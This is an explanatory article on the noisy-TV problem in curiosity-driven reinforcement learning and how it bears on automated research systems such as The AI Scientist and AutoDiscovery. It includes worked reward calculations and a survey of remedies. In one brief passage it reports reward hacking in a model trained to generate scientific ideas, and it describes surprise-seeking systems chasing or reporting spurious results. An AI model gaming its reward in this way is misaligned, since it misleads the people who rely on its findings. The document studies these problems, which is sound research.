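# The noisy-TV problem in automated scientific research

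## Background: curiosity rewards, the noisy TV and AI scientist systems

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of exploration in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some agents earn extra reward for observations they fail to predict, which usually leads them to explore unfamiliar parts of their surroundings. But pure randomness never becomes predictable, so an agent that comes across a television showing static can keep collecting the extra reward by watching it, without learning anything.

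The problem has become newly relevant with AI scientist systems, which use language models to propose hypotheses, run analyses or experiments, and report findings with little human direction. Some of these systems choose what to investigate based on how surprising the results turn out to be. Rewarding surprise can keep an agent watching a noisy television, and it might also lead an automated scientist towards results that earn reward without adding to knowledge, because they do not replicate, already follow from existing knowledge, or do not matter to anyone.

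### Rewards for the unexpected

In most reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the task and is called extrinsic. It might be points in a game, or a reward of 1 when a robot reaches its goal. When rewards are frequent, the agent can tell a slightly better move from a slightly worse one, but many tasks give a reward only at the end. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) compares this to looking for one cheese in a maze-like supermarket with no hint at any step of whether you are getting closer. The standard hard case was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play many Atari games, got 0% of the average human score on it, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*. An agent that moves more or less at random rarely sees more than a few of the first level's 24 rooms,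 and if it never finds a reward, it has nothing to learn from.

An intrinsic reward fills the gap. It is a reward that the agent computes for itself, and the usual recipe, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write out, simply adds it to the extrinsic one:

r(total) = r(extrinsic) + β · r(intrinsic)

The number β sets the weight of the agent's own, intrinsic reward relative to the task reward. Some designs base the intrinsic reward on novelty, or how rarely the agent has seen an observation. Others use prediction error, which is the most relevant design here.

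*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard version of the curiosity reward. Alongside the network that picks actions, the agent trains a forward model, a second network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. The reward is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forward model assigned to the actual outcome. In base 2, an outcome with probability one gives no reward, an outcome with probability one half gives 1 bit, and an outcome with probability one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. In practice, the experiments used the squared distance between the predicted and actual outcomes, which is equivalent, up to constants, if the model's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. The forward model keeps training on whatever the agent sees, so familiar places become predictable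 and stop producing reward, and the agent gets more reward by moving on.

Curiosity rewards work surprisingly well in games. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 environments with no task reward, and their two main variants still collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% and 70% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. The team's explanation is that designers lay out games to lead players onwards through new things, so seeking the unpredictable tends to coincide with making progress. The success in games may not carry over to research, because nobody arranged the natural world, or a table of survey data, so that surprising things are also useful.

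### The television in the maze

The thought experiment puts an agent in a maze where a valuable item is hidden. In Savinov and Lillicrap's version, the maze also holds a television, and the agent has the remote control. The television has a limited number of channels, each with its own show, and every press of the button switches to a channel at random. The agent has soon seen every show, but it still cannot predict which one will come next.

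Suppose the television has eight equally likely channels. The best possible forecast gives each a probability of one eighth, so every press yields 3 bits of surprise, no matter how many came before. A corridor of the maze may yield more on the first visit, but it yields almost nothing after a few visits, so the television eventually gives the most reward. Burda and colleagues state the general rule that, even with a perfect forward model, the expected reward for a random event equals its entropy, the average surprise of its outcomes. The agent will therefore look for the events with the highest entropy. OpenAI likens it to a gambler at a slot machine. The source of randomness doesn't have to be a screen. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, gave Quartz the example of light shimmering off a waterfall.

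Burda and colleagues had not seen the effect in their game experiments, so they built a nine-room maze to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. The team then added a television that showed random channels and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel.

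Two curiosity agents explored the maze, each receiving both the goal reward and the intrinsic reward. Their forward models predicted different summaries of the image. One used random features, which are the output of a neural network with fixed random weights. The other used inverse dynamics features, which come from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from the images just before and after it. These features should keep whatever the agent can affect and drop the rest, so they should give some protection against static on a distant wall, but they give much less against a television whose channel the agent can change.

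Without the television, both agents usually ended up reaching the goal every time, while an agent given only the goal reward never found it. With the television, both learned drastically more slowly, though Burda and colleagues note that, given enough time, the agents sometimes ended up reaching the goal consistently. Edwards told Quartz that an agent could pull away from the screen only when its surroundings seemed more interesting than the next thing on television.

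The experiment supports a milder claim than the thought experiment, that the TV delays agents for a long time but they occasionally escape. It was also small, since the paper's curves usually average three runs. The goal reward also gave these agents a reason to leave the TV, which an agent driven only by curiosity would lack. This matters for research because a system exploring a dataset by its own criteria often has no goal reward.

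The 2018 agents were small networks that learned from scratch, and researchers have since proposed many remedies, but Hou and colleagues still call robust exploration near a noisy television an open problem. They tested an agent with inverse dynamics features on a simulated car in a valley. It covered 90.9% of the possible states under normal conditions and 12.8% once they added an action that replaced the true observation with a random one. Better training would not remove the cause. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses a toy environment in which the agent chooses once between learning a hidden fact and keeping a random display switched on. Under the two prediction-based rewards that the paper examines, every policy that earns the maximum reward skips the hidden fact, so even an agent that optimised perfectly would skip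 it.

### Four sources of prediction error

An agent can measure the size of its prediction error but cannot identify the cause. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four causes of prediction error.

1. Too little data. The forward model has met few examples like this one, as when the agent opens a door for the first time.
2. Randomness. The outcome varies even when everything the model could know stays the same, as with a coin toss or the television.
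3. A model that lacks information or capacity. The outcome follows a rule, but the model does not receive the facts it would need, or is too simple to express the rule.
4. Failed optimisation. A good predictor exists within the model's reach, and training does not find it.

Only the first cause is worth rewarding, because it is the only one for which a large error means the agent will learn something from more observations. According to the paper, the error an agent measures in practice is a mixture of all four. Random network distillation, the method the paper is named after, is meant to avoid the second and third causes by giving the agent an artificial prediction task that contains neither.

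Despite the name "noisy TV", the third cause needs no noise. Savinov and Lillicrap describe an agent in a 3D maze that carried a laser-like gadget of no use for the task. The agent spent its time tagging walls with it instead of exploring. The appearance of a tagged wall was predictable in principle, but predicting it took more physics than the agent's model could handle, so each shot kept earning a curiosity reward. OpenAI attributes the noisy-TV problem to missing information and limited models as well as randomness. A scientific dataset can put a system in the same position when it omits the one variable that would explain a pattern.

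Two terms from statistics describe part of this problem. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be removed with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself or in its measurement, so it remains however much data is collected. Someone who picks up a bent coin has both kinds. After ten thousand tosses they know almost exactly how often it lands heads, but they are hardly better at predicting the next toss. The lowest achievable error can even be calculated, as in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which tests agents on a grid where half the cells show 200 new random black-or-white pixels at every visit. The best prediction is 0.5 for each pixel, which leaves a total error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the model trains.

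Burda and colleagues classify uncertainty from too little data as epistemic and uncertainty from randomness as aleatoric. A limited model or a failed optimisation fits neither label well, because the world may be regular and more data of the same sort may still not help. It is also hard for an agent to tell these cases apart. Hou and colleagues observe that most methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data before they filter out noise reliably, and that noise dominates exploration until then.

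### What an AI scientist system does

Language-model systems have written complete research papers since 2024. The best-documented is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes it phase by phase. The system works on machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program.

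The system first builds an archive of research ideas in a field the user names, each with a title, a reason the idea is interesting and a plan for an experiment. It searches the literature and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work. Then it writes the code and runs the experiments, starting either from a template that people supply or from scratch. When it starts from scratch, it tries many versions of the program as branches of a tree and continues from the best-performing one at each stage. It keeps notes as it goes, plots the results and writes them up as a conference paper with citations. Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it.

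In the published test, Yamada and colleagues still picked the most promising outputs at each stage, then submitted three papers to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as planned for any paper that succeeded. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist that found weak literature review and frequent experimental failures.

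Newer models produce far more. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic or a field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers expect would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, which was far from all of it. Systems that produce so much more than people can review need a way to choose which questions to spend computing time on and which results people should read.

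### Where surprise can act as a reward

One place a curiosity reward can enter is the training of the language model itself. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) train language models on problems with checkable answers and add a bonus for the perplexity of the model's own response, which measures how improbable the words were according to the model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists several related methods, including one that computes prediction errors over whole chains of reasoning. It also describes a method that does nearly the opposite and rewards the model for being certain. Training changes the model's weights, so a tendency to seek noise learned in training would carry over into every later task. In CDE the main reward still comes from the checkable answer, which limits the damage, but few open research questions have known answers to check against.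 A model can also learn to exploit a reward that has nothing to do with surprise. *Debate as Reward* (2026) reports numerous forms of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task well, in a model that its developers were training to produce scientific ideas.

Surprise can also guide a search without changing the model's weights. The system proposes a hypothesis, tests it, scores the outcome and uses the score to decide where to look next. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and McCallum, 2026) treats this loop as the common pattern in open-ended discovery. The leading example is AutoDiscovery, which searches for hypotheses whose test results change a language model's beliefs (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025, *AutoDiscovery*). This is the closest parallel to the agent in the maze, with a budget of experiments in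 place of the agent's time. A region of hypotheses that keeps producing surprise for a bad reason can use up that budget.

Finally, a system can use surprise to choose which results to report. This stage collects no new data, so surprise affects only what readers see. AutoDiscovery uses surprise here too, since its success is measured by the number of surprising hypotheses it finds. The AI Scientist's workshop test did not use surprise at this stage. Yamada and colleagues chose their three papers for fit with the workshop's topic, working code and correct formatting. A system that reports its most surprising results passes any errors among them on to other people. This harm has no counterpart in the maze, where an agent in front of a television wastes only its own time.

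### Chance in research results

In research, much of the randomness comes from sampling. Two groups of patients will differ a little in their recovery even if the drug one group took does nothing. The p-value of a result is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so about one in twenty tests of useless drugs will produce a significant result by chance. Statistical power is the probability that a study will reach significance when an effect of a given size exists, so a study with a power of 0.8 will miss such an effect one time in five.

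A prior is the set of probabilities an observer gives to the possible states of the world before seeing the data. Someone who has watched nine out of ten similar drugs fail might start with a prior of 0.1 that the next one works. The posterior is the set of probabilities after the observer updates the prior on the data using Bayes' rule. For this drug, a significant result from a trial with a power of 0.8 raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.64, a large change that still leaves more than a one-in-three chance that the drug does nothing.

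## Surprise, novelty, information gain and learning progress: how each responds to noise

Whether noise can trap an agent depends on its intrinsic reward. An agent rewarded for prediction error gets stuck watching the noisy television, but designers also use information gain, learning progress and novelty as rewards. Bayes' rule gives exact values of these rewards for a learner that repeatedly flips a coin, which is about the simplest noisy television.

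### One coin, four rewards

The coin is fair, but the learner does not know that. It starts with a uniform prior, meaning it considers every bias equally likely, from never landing heads to always landing heads. After n flips with h heads, Bayes' rule gives a forecast of (h + 1) / (n + 2) for heads on the next flip. The forecast is one half before any flips, two thirds after a single head, and one half again after 50 heads and 50 tails.

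Prediction error, or plain surprise, depends only on the probability p(x) that the learner gave to the outcome x:

surprise = −log₂ p(x)

The first flip of the fair coin yields 1 bit of surprise. After two heads in a row, a third head yields 0.42 bits and a tail yields 2 bits. Once the forecast settles near one half, every flip yields very nearly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten would settle at an average of 0.47 bits. A surprise-seeking learner that already knew the odds of both coins would therefore keep flipping the fair one.

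Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the coin itself that the learner expects from the next flip. With H for entropy and θ for the coin's bias, it is

information gain = H(next flip) − average of H(next flip, given θ)

where the average runs over the learner's current beliefs about θ. The first term is the learner's whole uncertainty about the flip. The second is what would remain if it knew the bias, so the difference is the epistemic part. For the first flip, this comes to 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the learner is fairly sure that the bias is close to one half, and the next flip offers only 1 − 0.993 = 0.007 bits. Over those 100 flips the learner collects about 103 bits of surprise but only 2.3 bits of information about the coin. Hou and colleagues define information gain by another route, as the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far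 one probability distribution lies from another) of the posterior from the prior. Averaged over the possible outcomes of the next flip, it gives the same numbers.

Learning progress is the fall in error that an observation brings about. The simplest version scores the same observation twice, before and after the learner has updated on it:

learning progress = error before the update − error after the update

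If the first flip lands heads, the forecast for heads moves from one half to two thirds. The surprise of that flip drops from 1 bit to 0.58 bits, so the reward is 0.42 bits. The 101st flip barely moves the forecast, and the reward is 0.014 bits.

Scoring an update on the flip that caused it exaggerates the improvement, though. The coin is fair, so the learner's first forecast of one half was already the best possible, and moving to two thirds raises its expected surprise on later flips to about 1.08 bits. Measured on fresh flips, learning progress over the whole run adds up to zero. The learner still gains information, because it becomes sure of the forecast it started with.

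Novelty ignores prediction and rewards rarity. *Curiosity-Critic* uses a common formula, in which N(s) is the number of times the agent has met the state s:

novelty = 1 / √N(s)

If the learner treats every flip as the same state, the reward falls from 1 to 0.1 after 100 flips. If the state is the exact sequence of flips so far, no state ever recurs and the reward stays at 1. A learner that counts sequences of the last ten flips has 1,024 possible states, and needs about 100,000 flips before its reward falls to 0.1. Whether a counting agent gets stuck therefore depends on how its designer defined a state. Similarly, a system that counts research hypotheses will treat almost every hypothesis as new if it compares exact wordings, but hardly any if it compares broad topics.

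The table gives the rewards side by side, in bits except for novelty.

| Reward | First flip | 101st flip, after 50 heads and 50 tails | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information gain | 0.28 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Learning progress, same flip scored twice | 0.42 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Novelty of "a coin flip" | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Novelty of the whole sequence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Information gain is arguably the best reward, because it distinguishes what the learner can still find out from what it cannot. But computing it requires a probability for everything the learner might believe. For a coin, that is a single curve, but for a neural network that predicts images, it is a distribution over all the network's weights. Hou and colleagues describe methods for approximating this distribution as computationally demanding and hard to scale to Atari games or robots. Most practical remedies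 for the noisy-TV problem use a substitute that requires less computation.

### From rewarding error to rewarding improvement

Researchers proposed rewarding improvement in prediction almost as early as they proposed rewarding prediction error. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) introduced the reward for error, which a controller receives whenever the world departs from its model's prediction. Boredom was meant to follow automatically, as familiar situations became predictable and stopped producing reward.

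Later the same year, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that randomness never stops producing reward, the flaw that the 2018 maze made famous. His solution was a second module that learns how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation. The reward is the change in that reliability, so a situation where the model is always equally wrong produces none.

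Schmidhuber tested the idea in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the curious system soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. Schmidhuber also wanted a system that would master the easy parts of a world before the parts that are learnable but hard. Such a system would need an internal estimate of how difficult each part is to learn.

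Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated the reward in terms of data compression. An efficient code uses −log₂ p(x) bits to record an outcome with forecast probability p(x). This number is also the outcome's surprise, so better forecasts reduce the storage needed. The agent stores its whole history and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. This reward measures learning progress over the whole history, whereas the 1991 version considered only the latest situation.

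Under a reward for compression progress, a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring. An agent can compress the dark room almost completely at once and can never compress the noise, so neither allows further progress. Schmidhuber therefore rejects the usual information-theoretic notion of surprise, under which the noise would be the most surprising input.

He also proposed that compression progress drives scientists. On this account, a discovery is an unusually large improvement in compression. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that greatly compresses many observations of falling apples and other objects. Einstein's general relativity compresses them further because it explains deviations from Newton's predictions.

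The account fits these examples well, but Schmidhuber illustrates it without testing it. It also has a problem for automated research, because the number of bits saved depends on what the agent happened to record. A dull regularity in a year of camera footage could save far more bits than the discovery that a drug works, if the drug trial fills only a small table. Schmidhuber keeps this kind of interest separate from any outside reward. He also assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

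### Subtracting the noise

One way to repair prediction error is to estimate how much of it is noise and pay only for the rest. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, do this with an agent that predicts two things for every pixel of the next image, its value and how much that value is likely to vary. The reward, averaged over pixels, is

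reward = (actual value − predicted value)² − η · (predicted noise)

where the designer sets η. For the coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, a forecast of one half gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. The variance of a fair coin is also 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero. The training rule stops the network from dismissing every error as noise. An error counts for less where the network predicted high noise, but each prediction of high noise carries a cost of its own.

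The method worked in several small tests. In one, a network had to predict the image that followed a handwritten digit. A 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error reward stayed much higher for the random pairs, but the corrected reward became equal for both. Another test used grid mazes of four and six rooms, with an added action that scrambled about half of the next observation. With this action available, the ordinary curious agent visited far fewer states, while the number visited by the corrected agent barely changed.

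The team also found a noisy-TV problem that nobody had deliberately added, in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. A curious agent learned to keep leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the explosions nor the banks' new positions. Its score rose because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply. The corrected agent covered more of the maze but scored worse, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration in this game.

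The method's main weakness is its noise estimate. The network learns this estimate from its own errors, so a pattern it has not yet learned can be counted as noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean subtraction is not guaranteed, and that the estimates may become less reliable as the agent moves further into unfamiliar territory, where it most needs them. It is also uncertain in practice how much noise to subtract. The team set η to 2 in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders.

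Later tests were less favourable. When Hou and colleagues repeated the digit experiment, the corrected reward took about 400 training steps to stop distinguishing the random pairs from the fixed ones, and until then an agent would have preferred the random pairs. In their simulated car task, the same method covered 33.0% of the possible states without noise and 13.2% with it.

### Judging a prediction in hindsight

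Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, illustrate a different approach with a bet on a hidden die. You bet on a six and lose. You could not have predicted the loss, but afterwards you can infer that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that and the rules, the loss was certain, so playing again would teach you nothing about how the game works. If you did not know the rules, you could not have explained the result even afterwards, and further bets might be worth making.

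The agent therefore measures how well it can reconstruct an outcome given how chance turned out. After each step, one network takes the situation, the action and the outcome, and produces a summary of the chance element. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and this summary. The agent is rewarded for any remaining error, which should reflect rules it has not learned. For the television, the summary would contain the channel that came up, so an agent that had learned what each channel looks like would earn no reward by watching.

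In this design, if the summary simply copied the outcome, reconstruction would always be perfect and the agent would get no curiosity reward. Jarrett and colleagues prevent this with a second term that penalises any statistical dependence between the summary and the situation or action. This keeps whatever the agent could have predicted beforehand out of the summary.

They added the method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity agent that predicts a learned summary of the next observation. They report state-of-the-art exploration of Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, a standard way of adding randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the previous move. The method did not reduce performance when sticky actions were turned off.

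The second term remains difficult because the agent has to detect a dependence before it can penalise it, and detecting that an outcome depends on the situation is much the same task as learning to predict that outcome. A subtle rule can therefore end up in the summary as if it were chance, and the agent then loses the reward for investigating it. If the summary contains too little, the chance element it leaves out continues to produce reward.

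### Monitoring learning progress

Hou and colleagues return to Schmidhuber's idea of paying for improvement. Their agent has a prediction model, which it retrains at intervals, and an error model, which learns how large the errors of the previous version tended to be in each situation. The reward is

reward = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

In front of a television, both versions of the model predict equally badly, so the reward averages zero. The error model is used because comparing two versions on one observation would be unreliable. The earlier one might have predicted that observation well by luck, which would make the reward negative even though the agent had learned something.

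Hou and colleagues call this reward a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that one rises with the other. Their theorem proves only that the reward is at least as large as information gain divided by a constant, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. The analysis also assumes that observation errors are independent and follow a bell-shaped distribution, and they say other cases are difficult to analyse. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on its experiments.

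The results with noise are encouraging. In the digit test, the rewards for fixed and random pairs both reached zero after about 150 steps. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the agent reached 1,434 when a wall showed flickering pixels and 1,340 when one of its actions replaced its view with a random photograph. Both totals were higher than any rival's. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did best, reaching 1,276.

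The car task shows more clearly that protection against noise can reduce exploration when there is no noise. Learning-progress monitoring covered 76.5% of the states without noise, less than four of the six other methods, and 67.0% with noise. An ensemble method, which rewards disagreement among several models, covered 91.2% without noise and 61.0% with it. The lead of learning-progress monitoring under noise is uncertain because there were only five runs and its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Another reward may work better where no noisy television is expected.

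### A grid where half the cells are noise

*Curiosity-Critic* compares several of these rewards on its half-random grid of 30 by 30 cells, using the same prediction model for each. In the learnable half, every cell has a fixed pattern of pixels, and neighbouring cells show shifted copies of one another, so learning one helps with the next. The agent starts in the noisy half and takes 35,000 steps. Its score is the model's average error on the 450 learnable cells.

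The paper's own method subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain once training is complete:

reward = current error − estimated final error

A small network, the critic, learns this estimate from the errors that remain just after each update. The formula also covers both of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards. Setting the final error to zero gives prediction error, and replacing it with the error after a single update gives one-step learning progress.

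The comparison includes two versions of random network distillation, in which the reward is the error in imitating a fixed random network. This error tends to be high for unfamiliar inputs. One version received the agent's position and the other received the pixels. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Reward | Error on learnable cells | Share of last 5,000 steps in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
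| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| *Curiosity-Critic* | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error ended up with a model no better than an untrained one. The two versions of random network distillation use the same method, but as with the coin counts, their response to noise depends on how they measure familiarity. An agent that judges familiarity by position gradually stops treating a noisy cell as new, while one that judges it by pixels treats the cell as new at every visit.

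One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random. It behaved well on the coin, but that learner used exact Bayesian updates. A neural network's error after a single update only roughly predicts its eventual error, and *Curiosity-Critic* attributes the poor result to rewards that this imprecision produced on noisy cells. The result is less informative about learning progress in general, because random movement was unusually effective on this grid, which has no walls and whose learnable half was next to the starting point. A random walker would rarely have reached that half in a maze.

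The result for visit counts is harder to explain. The counting agent spent more of its late steps in the learnable half than the random walker did, yet its error was more than twice as high. A simpler critic, which kept a separate estimate for each cell, reached an error of 1.91 with only 32.0% of its late steps in that half. The paper attributes the counting agent's poor learning to the time it kept spending on noisy cells, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The order of visits may also matter, because one network models all the cells and an update on noise can disturb what it has learned about other cells.

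### When a pattern looks like noise

All these remedies rely on the model's past performance to estimate what it could still learn, so they cannot distinguish noise from a pattern that the model has not begun to learn.

Surprise and information gain can both fail to distinguish a predictable sequence from noise. Suppose the coin is rigged to alternate strictly between heads and tails. After 100 flips there are still 50 of each, so every figure in the coin table stays the same. Surprise stays near 1 bit and information gain falls to 0.007 bits, even though the previous flip perfectly predicts the next. Information gain measures uncertainty only among the hypotheses the learner already holds, and this learner holds none in which one flip affects another.

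A richer set of hypotheses would detect the pattern in the alternating coin, but no set that a computer can search completely would detect every pattern. Schmidhuber notes that no general method finds the shortest program that produces given data. Failure to compress a sequence therefore does not prove that it is random. His ideal agent loses interest in data that, given its experience so far, will apparently remain incompressible, and in data that would take too much effort to make compressible. This is a reasonable way to use limited resources, but the agent can misjudge the data in either case.

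The same confusion occurred briefly in the *Curiosity-Critic* grid. For about the first 500 steps, the critic's estimate of the final error rose on the learnable cells as well as the noisy ones, because the model was still bad at both. It then fell as the model improved, which happened quickly because the patterns were easy.

The agent might abandon a harder pattern before learning it. If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and the extra visits correct the estimate. But if the critic mistakes a learnable cell for noise, the reward disappears and no longer draws the agent back to collect the data that would correct the mistake. In the grid experiment, three moves in ten were random, which occasionally brought the agent back to such cells. An automated scientist that follows its reward more strictly would need some similar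 way to return to abandoned questions.

What counts as noise also depends on the learner. *Curiosity-Critic* acknowledges that a model with limited capacity will treat any error it cannot reduce as noise, and presents this as an efficient use of that capacity. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a working draft on curious agents, makes the same point about people, observing that someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology.

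An agent in a maze can usually give up on whatever it cannot learn soon, but doing so in science can mean abandoning the observations that matter most. For anyone working only with Newton's law, further observation did not reduce the prediction errors that general relativity later explained. A system rewarded for recent learning progress would have had little reason to keep studying them.

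## Bayesian surprise as a reward for hypothesis search

In theory, AutoDiscovery's reward should resist noise if the observer follows Bayes' rule and remembers what it has seen. The reward is Bayesian surprise, the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing evidence. Averaged over the possible outcomes, it equals information gain, which had almost vanished after 100 flips of the fair coin. But AutoDiscovery's observer is a language model, and its "belief" is a count of its answers to a true-or-false question.

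### From a dataset to a reward

Agarwal and colleagues developed AutoDiscovery at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A user gives the system a dataset, a description of its contents and a budget of hypotheses to test, but no research question. The system then repeats five steps.

1. The language model plans an analysis of the dataset and states a hypothesis that predicts the result.
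2. The system shows the model the hypothesis alone and asks several times whether it is true.
3. The model writes a Python program for the analysis, and the system runs it. The model gets up to six attempts to produce working code, and can revise a failed analysis once.
4. The system shows the model the result and asks the same number of times again.
5. The system converts the answers into two probability distributions. It gives a reward of 1 if the average belief has crossed 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

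The instructions for the first step encourage the model to combine columns into new variables, study subsets of the data and try complex statistical models. The system repeats its question because a single answer would show only whether "true" or "false" is more likely, not by how much. The model generates text with some randomness, so its answers can vary, and the proportion that are "true" can serve as a measure of confidence. The main experiments used 30 answers per round from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

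Both distributions are Beta distributions, a standard way to describe beliefs about the bias of a coin. The uniform prior in the earlier coin example is Beta(1, 1). Each head adds 1 to the first number and each tail adds 1 to the second. AutoDiscovery treats a "true" answer as a head and a "false" answer as a tail. If k₁ of n answers are "true" before the analysis and k₂ of n are "true" after it, then

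prior = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

posterior = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Suppose the system queries the model ten times before the analysis and ten times after it. In the first round the model returns "true" twice, which gives Beta(3, 9) with a mean of 0.25. In the second it returns "true" all ten times, which gives Beta(13, 9) with a mean of 0.59. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior is about 3.2 nats, or 4.6 bits. Because the mean has crossed 0.5, this is a belief-shift surprisal and the reward is 1.

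Eight "true" answers in the second round would have been the minimum needed to earn the reward, because the posterior mean reaches 0.5 once the two rounds together contain as many "true" answers as "false" ones. The reward does not depend on the size of the divergence.

The posterior pools the model's answers from before and after it sees the evidence, because the model does not combine new evidence with its prior on its own. Agarwal and colleagues showed this with the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. GPT-4o's prior mean was 0.96, but after it was given 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the mean of its answers dropped to 0.51, as if it had no prior. Pooling the two rounds of answers gave 0.74. The update is therefore calculated outside the model, with a formula that by default gives the prior and the new evidence equal weight, however strong the evidence is.

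### What the count leaves out

The formulas don't include the number of rows in the dataset, the effect size or the p-value, so these affect the reward only if the model takes them into account when it answers. For the drug with a prior probability of 0.1, a significant result from a trial with 0.8 power raised the probability to 0.64. A significant result from a small trial with 0.2 power would raise it only to 0.31, below the 0.5 threshold. AutoDiscovery can reward the two trials differently only if the model answers "true" less often after reading about the small trial.

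Asking the model more times also makes the same evidence look stronger. With 30 answers per round in the same proportions as before (6 "true" answers in the first round and 30 in the second), the divergence rises from 3.2 to 9.9 nats without any new data. The 30 answers are not independent observations, because they all come from one model reading one set of results.

Agarwal and colleagues also define the belief narrowly, as a belief about the dataset's support for the hypothesis, although the prompt just asks whether the hypothesis is true. If two groups of patients in the dataset differ by chance, a model that answers "true" after seeing the difference is right about the dataset but may be wrong about patients outside it.

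The model's answers also add some randomness. Suppose the model is evenly split on a hypothesis both before and after the analysis, so each answer is like a coin toss. The published rule counts a surprisal whenever the two means fall on opposite sides of 0.5, or when only one of them is exactly 0.5. With 30 answers per round, this happens about 35% of the time, even though the analysis gave the model no new information. Such a hypothesis would create a small noisy-TV problem within the reward itself. How much this matters depends on how many hypotheses leave the model undecided, and Agarwal and colleagues report that many lie near the boundary.

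Their February 2026 revisions reduce the problem. The reward now grows with the change in the mean, which in the coin-toss case would be only about 0.05 on average. The model can also choose between five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or decline to comment. Users can set how much weight the new evidence gets relative to the prior. In a later study, Agarwal and colleagues count a surprisal when the average answer moves by at least 0.3, whichever side of 0.5 it starts on. The searches reported below used the original yes-or-no reward.

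### Following the branches that pay

AutoDiscovery uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose its next hypothesis. Each hypothesis is a node in the tree. When the system extends a node, it shows the model all the hypotheses and results on the path back to the root and asks for a new analysis, so a branch tends to develop into a line of inquiry. After each test, the system adds the reward to the total for every node on that path.

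To decide where to go next, the system scores each branch:

score = (surprisals in the branch / tests in the branch) + C · √(2 ln(tests under the parent) / tests in the branch)

The first term is the branch's success rate so far. The second is large for branches the system has rarely tried, and the constant C sets its weight. Progressive widening lets a node have more children only as the system visits it more often.

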